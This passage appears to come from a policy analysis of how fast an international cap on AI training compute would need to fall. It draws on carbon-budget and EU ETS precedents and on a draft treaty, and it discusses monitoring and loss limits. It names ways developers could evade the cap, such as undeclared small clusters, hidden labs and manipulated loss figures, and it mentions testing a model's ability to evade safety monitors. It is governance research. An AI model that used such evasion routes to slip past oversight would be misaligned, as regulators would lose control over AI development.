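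In November 2025 the Global Carbon Project, an international research group, estimated that 170 billion tonnes of the carbon budget remained from the start of 2026 for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. That is about four years of current emissions, and subtracting emissions in 2026 leaves roughly 130 billion tonnes. The budget fell by 330 billion tonnes between the start of 2020 and the start of 2026. Emissions account for about 250 billion of that fall, and revised estimates for roughly 80 billion. The revisions therefore reduced the budget by nearly as much as moving from 50% to 67% confidence would have.

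Two differences limit the comparison with compute. A carbon budget is a running total, so countries can partly make up for high emissions now with deeper cuts later. A compute cap applies to each model separately, and restraint on later models does not make up for a dangerous one. The global carbon budget also has no legal force. By the end of 2026 the world will have emitted nearly all of the 300 billion tonnes that the IPCC associated with an 83% chance of success, without any government breaking a binding limit. Publishing how much less the world could emit for a better chance of success did not persuade governments to cut emissions that far.

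### The European Union's falling emissions cap

The EU Emissions Trading System is legally binding. Power plants, factories and airlines must hold a permit for each tonne they emit, and the number of new permits falls every year by a percentage of a fixed reference amount. This percentage is called the "linear reduction factor", and until lawmakers change it, the cap falls by the same number of tonnes each year.

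| Period | Linear reduction factor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | 1.74% | Past |
| 2021–2023 | 2.2% | Past |
| 2024–2027 | 4.3% | In force |
| 2028–2030 | 4.4% | Adopted |
| 2031–2035 | 3.7% | Proposed in July 2026 |
| 2036–2040 | 1.7% | Proposed in July 2026 |

Lawmakers derived these factors from emissions targets, with no explicit allowance for uncertainty. The early cap turned out too loose because companies needed fewer permits than expected after the 2008 financial crisis, and a large surplus built up. The EU responded with steeper cuts and a reserve that takes surplus permits off the market. According to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*, the reserve began operating in 2019 and had invalidated 3.2 billion permits by the end of 2024.

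A compute cap could loosen in a similar way, through a change outside the regulator's control. The EU had time to recover, since its reserve started more than ten years after the crisis and could still cancel unused permits. Under a compute cap, efficiency growth could use up the starting buffer within a year or two, and no reserve can cancel a model that a developer has already trained. Efficiency is also harder to measure than the number of permits in circulation, because developers keep many of their algorithmic improvements secret.

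The EU's schedule, which lowers the cap by a fixed amount each year, wouldn't suit a compute cap either. Algorithmic efficiency grows multiplicatively, so a compute cap has to fall by a factor each year. A cap that fell each year by 4.4% of its starting level would still be at 56% of that level after ten years.

Reform changed direction in 2026, when the European Commission proposed slowing the cap's decline. Its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) argues that the present rate of decline would bring the cap to zero around 2040, which is further than EU climate law requires. Under the proposed factors, the cap would fall by 27% of the reference amount between 2031 and 2040, compared with 44% if the 4.4% factor continued. The reserve would also absorb surplus permits at half the present rate. The European Parliament and the member states still have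 to agree to the changes.

*EU ETS*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, cites intense pressure from member states and persistently high energy costs as reasons for the review. *Out of balance*, by the German environmental research institute Öko-Institut, warns that a higher cap could weaken the carbon price and prolong dependence on fossil fuels. The proposal relies partly on emissions cuts that the EU would buy abroad. As a safeguard, the factor would be 2.7% instead of 1.7% if suitable credits proved unavailable, according to ICAP, a forum for governments with carbon markets.

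The EU is proposing this relaxation while its cap is still falling by less than 5% of the reference amount a year. A compute cap that fell by a factor of 10 or 50 a year would reach its most restrictive levels within a year or two, and the parties would probably face similar demands to slow it well before they knew whether it was falling too fast.

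## Where to put the safety margin and when to revise it

The 50× schedule puts the whole safety margin in the decline rate. The parties could instead start the cap lower, cut it more often, or correct the rate as evidence arrives, any of which can make a slower decline acceptable.

### Exchanging a buffer for a slower rate

Let B be the starting buffer, g true efficiency growth and d the decline rate, all on the logarithmic scale used before. After T years, drift has loosened the effective cap by (g − d) × T orders of magnitude. The cap permits a dangerous model once this exceeds the buffer:

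(g − d) × T > B

g > d + B ÷ T

To keep the chance of this at 10%, the right-hand side must equal the 90th percentile of efficiency growth, g90:

d = g90 − B ÷ T

Under the working distribution, g90 is 1.70 orders of magnitude a year, or 50×. With a tenfold buffer (B = 1) and a period of two years (T = 2), the cap falls by d = 1.70 − 1/2 = 1.20 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 16. Without logarithms, the annual factor is 50 ÷ buffer^(1/T).

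| Starting buffer | Rate needed over 1 year | Over 2 years | Over 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50× | 50× | 50× |
| 3.2× | 16× | 28× | 37× |
| 10× | 5× | 16× | 28× |
| 100× | No cut needed | 5× | 16× |

The buffer only has to last until the parties can measure efficiency growth reliably and change the rate, so T can be shorter than the life of the agreement. If that takes one year, a tenfold buffer lets the cap fall by only 5× that year, even if efficiency grows 50×. But growth that fast would use up the buffer by the review, and the parties would have to cut the cap 50× a year from then on.

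If the parties create a buffer by lowering the first cap, developers also lose more useful models. Suppose the danger level is 10^24 FLOP on the start date. The parties could start the cap there and cut it 50× in the first year, or start at 10^23 and cut 5×. Both caps end the year at 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and both have a 10% chance of failing by then. The second cap is lower on every day before that, by a factor of ten on the first day.

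The advantage of a fixed buffer is that it protects against errors that exist from the start. If a new invention suddenly cut training compute by 7.2×, as the transformer is thought to have done, a tenfold buffer would absorb it at any point in the agreement, provided that drift had not already used the buffer up. A margin built into the cap's rate of decline accumulates slowly. If the cap fell 50× a year while efficiency grew 10× a year, the margin would take about 15 months to reach 7.2×.

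Uncertainty about the danger level is an even better reason to set the first cap low. If the best estimate of the buffer is 10×, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, there is a 16% chance that the first cap already permits a dangerous model, and no decline rate can correct that. Reducing the chance to 10% would require nearly halving the first cap. It is better to build the margin against error in the trend into the decline rate, because that error grows every year and would eventually exceed a fixed buffer.

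The floor of roughly 10^22 FLOP limits both a lower starting cap and a faster schedule. The 16× schedule would take the cap from 10^24 to 4 × 10^21 FLOP in two years, which is below the floor. If the cap has to stop at 10^22, the chance of failure by the end of the second year is 18% instead of 10%. Starting lower does not help, because it only moves the cap closer to the floor. If a dangerous model needs 10^25 FLOP at the start, the parties can keep the chance of failure below 10% for at most 21 months, however they divide the margin. If it needs 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 28 months.

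### How often to cut

The formula assumes that the cap falls continuously. A treaty would more likely lower it in steps, and the effective cap would rise between them as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows 10× a year, the effective cap rises 1.8× between quarterly steps and 10× between annual ones.

If the interval between cuts is τ years, the cap is loosest just before each cut, when the parties have made only T − τ years' worth of reductions. The required rate is then

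d = (g90 × T − B) ÷ (T − τ)

provided that the buffer lasts until the first cut. The last column of the table applies this to a tenfold buffer over two years, ignoring the floor.

| Interval between cuts | Loosening at 10× a year | Loosening at 50× a year | Decline rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | None | None | 16× |
| One month | 1.2× | 1.4× | 18× |
| One quarter | 1.8× | 2.7× | 23× |
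| Six months | 3.2× | 7.1× | 40× |
| One year | 10× | 50× | None is enough |

With yearly cuts, there is an even chance that efficiency growth uses up the tenfold buffer before the first cut, however large that cut is. The 2023 treaty drafts that proposed annual meetings would have this problem. The parties could avoid it by making each cut at the beginning of the interval it covers, but this is the same as starting with a lower cap. If efficiency grows 16× a year, the first cap would have to be divided by 2 for quarterly cuts and by 16 for yearly ones.

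Monthly cuts bring little further benefit and would be awkward. A large training run can last for months, so developers would need to know which cap applied to a run already under way. Quarterly cuts, announced well ahead and applied to runs by their starting date, seem a reasonable compromise. This would make long runs more of a loophole, because a developer could start one just before a cut and keep the higher cap, although the run would at least be limited to the training methods available when it started.

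### The MIRI draft's thresholds

The MIRI draft of November 2025 relies on a buffer and has no schedule of cuts. Scher and colleagues set three limits:

- 10^24 FLOP, above which they prohibit training
- 10^23 FLOP, above which they prohibit further training of models that existed before the agreement
- 10^22 FLOP, above which developers need approval and monitoring

They chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained with that much compute and 2025 algorithms not to be dangerous, and because it leaves "a buffer against algorithmic progress". They do not estimate the size of this buffer. They compare the cap with DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If models trained with slightly more compute than DeepSeek-V3 were dangerous, the buffer would be 3×, and algorithmic efficiency growing 10× a year would use it up in less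 than six months.

The buffer also shrinks while governments negotiate. Between August 2025 and December 2026, efficiency would improve 4.3× at the draft's figure of 3× a year, and about 21× at 10× a year. To preserve the intended buffer, an agreement signed in December 2026 would have to start at about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP at the slower rate, or 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP at the faster one. Scher and colleagues write that models trained at the limit may be much more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. Drafters could write the first cap as a formula based on the signing date, so that a delay does not loosen it.

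After signing, the draft agreement would rely on its research restrictions to limit efficiency growth. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved algorithms and data preparation methods. If this stopped efficiency growth, a fixed cap would be enough. But suppose the restrictions have a 50% chance of stopping growth completely and a 50% chance of having no effect. A fixed cap with a tenfold buffer would then have a 25% chance of permitting a dangerous model within one year and a 41% chance within two.

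The draft's limit on unmonitored hardware makes the cap difficult to cut. Anyone may keep 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. These chips can perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, or about 5 × 10^23 in a year. The prohibition at 10^24 is therefore fairly safe from a single small cluster, which would need two years to reach it. If the cap were halved, the same cluster could reach it in about a year.

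To keep the evasion time at two years, the parties would have to halve the permitted cluster every time they halved the cap. If the cap falls 10× a year, that means every 110 days. The draft gives governments 120 days to find all their clusters above the limit and move them into declared facilities, so each search would still be under way when the next one began. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might fall from 16 chips to eight, which would allow just one halving of the cap. They admit that even 16 is likely to be hard to enforce.

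The 10^23 FLOP limit on further training is weaker still. Sixteen H100s can reach it in 73 days and could do five times that much training in a year. Their operators could start from an existing model, because developers have openly released many of the 50 to 100 models that took more than 10^24 FLOP. Much of the recent progress has come from such further training. A revised draft should probably address the size of unmonitored clusters first, since lowering the cap or the limit on further training would achieve little while 16 chips can exceed it undetected.

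The draft lets a technical body propose new thresholds. The body's director-general can change the compute limits, the cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto the change.

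This makes it easy to tighten the cap for a month but hard to keep it tight. A fixed cap gets looser as efficiency grows, so a government that can veto cuts can in effect loosen the cap. A government whose developers had secretly found better methods would have an obvious reason to veto cuts.

### Evidence that could change the rate

The monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are the draft's main source of evidence. Developers would have to submit their training code and data for review, and inspectors could ask for copies of the model during and after training. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to evaluate these models to track algorithmic progress and adjust the thresholds. The records from these runs would be far better than the published data used for today's estimates, because they would include the compute and methods for every run.

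Efficiency measurements from approved runs would cover only people who obey the rules. If those runs may use only approved methods, they will show little efficiency growth even while a hidden laboratory makes rapid progress. A low measured rate would therefore be poor evidence for lowering the cap more slowly. A high rate would be more informative, since it would mean that methods were improving despite the restrictions.

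The monitored band also disappears as the cap falls. A 50× schedule reaches 10^22 FLOP after 14 months, and from then on no legal run is large enough to need monitoring. The parties could begin monitoring at 10^21, but 16 H100s can finish a run of that size in less than 18 hours, and inspectors would have little hope of finding undeclared runs.

A more direct method is to retrain a model to the same capability at regular intervals, using the best available methods, and record how much compute it takes. Suppose each exercise measures the required compute with a standard error of a factor of 1.5. Two exercises three months apart would give the parties almost no information about the annual rate, because its standard error would be a factor of ten. Five exercises over a year would reduce it to a factor of about 1.7. If the estimated rate was again 10× a year, combining it with the working distribution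 would lower the 10% rule's rate from 50× to about 18×.

That is a large gain from five training runs, but it depends on developers sharing their best methods. A developer who wanted a slower schedule could withhold some. The choice of target capability also matters, since progress tends to look slower on an easy capability than on a hard one. The technical body would be collecting the most efficient training methods in the world, which would attract espionage. It might have to run the exercise inside a secure facility and publish only the compute figure.

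Pretraining loss would respond faster. If developers all train at the legal limit and their loss keeps falling, their algorithms or data must be improving. Inspectors who already have copies of the models could measure the loss on text that the developers have never seen. This would not capture gains from reinforcement learning, so inspectors would also need to test the finished models.

### Detecting an acceleration

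A rate based on a year of data is of little use if the pace changes in the meantime. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simulates capability scores in which progress suddenly doubles in speed, to test how soon researchers could notice. The method detected the doubling within two to three months, but with the 38% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier.

The paper's other results suggest why false alarms are so common. Frontier capability normally rises by 0.55 points a year, so doubling that rate adds only about 0.14 extra points in three months. The ten most capable models in the data were within about 0.2 points of each other. One unusually good or bad release can therefore look like a change in the trend.

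If the pace of progress doubled and nobody noticed for three months, the cap would loosen by an extra 2.3×, using the earlier rough conversion from capability to compute. A tenfold buffer could absorb that and give the parties a few more months to argue about whether the acceleration was real. Without a buffer, they would have to respond before they could be sure.

Whether the parties should tighten the cap after an uncertain alarm depends on the harm ratio, r, where a cap that is too loose is r times as harmful as one that is too tight by the same amount. Tightening has a lower expected harm whenever the chance of a real acceleration is above 1 ÷ (r + 1). Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, and that the test never misses a doubling. An alarm then raises the chance to 23%, so most alarms are still false, and the parties should tighten only if the harm ratio is above about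 3.4. For example, they should tighten at a ratio of 10, where the threshold is 9%, but wait for more data at a ratio of 1, where it is 50%.

So a test with many false alarms can still be useful, as long as the response is temporary. For example, the parties could bring forward the next quarterly cut, then skip the following one if later data showed no acceleration.

Detection has been slower in practice than in the simulation. Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, using data that ran to November 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted unseen data. Two years after the event, it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Nobody was obliged to look for the change as it happened, so a dedicated body might detect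 one sooner, but it would have fewer new models to study if a cap slowed releases.

The size of an acceleration is also hard to measure. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's own capability scores up to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Growth increased by 1.86× if the trend breaks at Claude Opus 4.5, or by 4.28× if it breaks one model later, at Opus 4.6. A government could defend either number from the same scores, so an agreement that linked the cap to measured progress would have to fix the method for choosing the break before anyone saw the data.

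Measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research might give earlier warning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan wants developers to do this. The measured speedup should rise before most of the efficiency gains it causes. Independent inspectors would have to collect the figure, since a developer could easily understate it.

### Automatic cuts, expert judgment and one-way rules

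The main advantage of an automatic schedule is that nobody has to agree to each cut. During a stalemate, the cap keeps falling, whereas under the MIRI draft it would stay where it is. Developers can also plan ahead because they know what they will be allowed to train next year.

But an automatic schedule cannot adjust to another algorithmic breakthrough like the transformer, and it keeps lowering the cap even if the research restrictions work. The parties may not stick to it either. The EU has raised the decline rate of its emissions cap several times, and the European Commission now proposes to lower that rate. An automatic schedule is better understood as a default that governments must make some effort to change.

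Expert discretion deals with surprises better. A technical body could use everything the inspectors know, including secrets that governments would never publish. But the evidence leaves a lot of room for judgment. If respectable methods give both 1.86× and 4.28×, each government can appoint experts who sincerely prefer the number it likes. Experts also need time, and if algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year, every three months of deliberation loosens the cap by another 1.8×.

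A third design makes the cap easier to tighten than to loosen, which follows from the harm ratio. Aguirre proposes a strict version that would raise a compute limit only when that is safe. The weakness of a one-way rule is that estimates of efficiency growth are noisy, and the rule tightens the cap after high estimates without loosening it after low ones.

Suppose true growth is a steady 10× a year, and a technical body makes an independent estimate every quarter with a standard error of 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the decline rate can go up but never down, it will follow the highest estimate so far. After eight estimates, that would typically be about 27× a year. With monthly estimates of the same quality, it would be about 38× after two years. More frequent reviews make the error worse, even though each estimate is unbiased. The excess would add an unplanned safety margin to the one the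 parties had already chosen.

Basing each decision on all the estimates so far, instead of only the latest one, would remove most of this effect. An expiry date on emergency cuts, like the draft's 30 days, would also remove most of it. But the draft makes the mistake of letting a single veto end the cut on the thirty-first day.

Combining the three designs looks better than using any one alone. The cap would fall every quarter by default. The technical body could speed up the decline for a limited time, say two quarters, and only a joint decision of the Council could stop the speed-up. Slowing the default rate would require both a year of pooled evidence and the Council's agreement. Each government could therefore veto loosening, but neither could block a temporary speed-up alone.

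The main argument against this is political. A government that considered the cap much too tight could get no relief without its rival's consent, and it might leave the agreement. Exemptions could reduce that risk. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body approve particular activities above the prohibited level, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, under supervision and subject to a veto. Exempting one useful model concedes much less than raising the cap for everyone, and it reduces the harm done by a cap that is too tight. But exemptions would also attract developers who want to pass off a general-purpose model as a medical one, so inspectors would have to check what the finished model could do.

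### Limiting loss instead of compute

A limit on pretraining loss seems to avoid all this trouble with rates, because better algorithms bring a developer closer to the limit.

Pachocki proposed such limits in November 2026 as a voluntary standard for companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, and suggests that developers commit to a first limit based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent.

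A loss limit would still need a margin, and its size should still depend on how quickly a developer could cross it. At the pace that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's results since early 2026, a developer would go from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier pace.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss can stay the same while capability rises, as it did between GPT-4o and o3. Faisal reports a smaller example from Kaplan's reply, in which three versions of Claude Sonnet had capability scores of 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against about 0.90) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). A limit set between these two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable model. Kaplan thinks loss gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

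A loss limit could also change what developers do. Lorica summarises two of Kaplan's concerns. One is that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, which is the familiar problem of unused progress. The other is that they would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. This concern is more specific to loss limits, because a compute cap that counts reinforcement learning, as the MIRI draft's does, gives developers no such reason to prefer it.

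In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much AI progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, fitting each model's capability as a linear function of its release date and its pretrained base model's loss, adjusted for differences in tokenization. At a fixed loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress would have continued under a fixed loss limit.

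A fixed compute cap does about equally well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* attributes 0.30 of the 0.55 points of yearly progress (54%) to algorithms and data, which a fixed cap would also leave untouched. The two studies use different models and periods, so the near match is partly luck. But it undermines the idea that a loss limit needs no schedule. If capability keeps rising at a fixed loss, the limit has to move towards higher losses over time, and someone has to choose how fast. There is much less evidence for that rate than for algorithmic efficiency. Ivanov also doubts how well the result applies to leading companies, especially once a limit gives them a reason to concentrate on later training.

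Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough that later training alone could produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on loss would come too late to prevent that. They would still welcome such a limit as a first standard that companies could improve.

Loss is also harder to police. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their loss per token is lower and a naive comparison would put them closer to any limit. Ivanov's adjustment shows that this can be fixed, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared test text. They worry more about deliberate manipulation. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones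 they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities.

Companies that have agreed to admit auditors might accept this. Kaplan supports placing auditors inside laboratories, and Faisal reports that Kaplan would replace a single loss limit with three measures: capability after all training, the ability to evade safety monitors, and the effect of AI on the speed of research. These measures are closer to what the parties care about, but each can be taken only on a finished model, when it is too late for a prohibition.

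A compute cap remains the better legal limit between rival states because it applies before training starts, but loss could help determine how fast the cap should fall. A METR employee, speaking personally and quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, considers loss a better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Under a cap, such efficiency gains would lower the loss in runs of the same size. The technical body could treat an unexpectedly large fall in loss as grounds for making the next cut sooner, without comparing one company's loss with another's.
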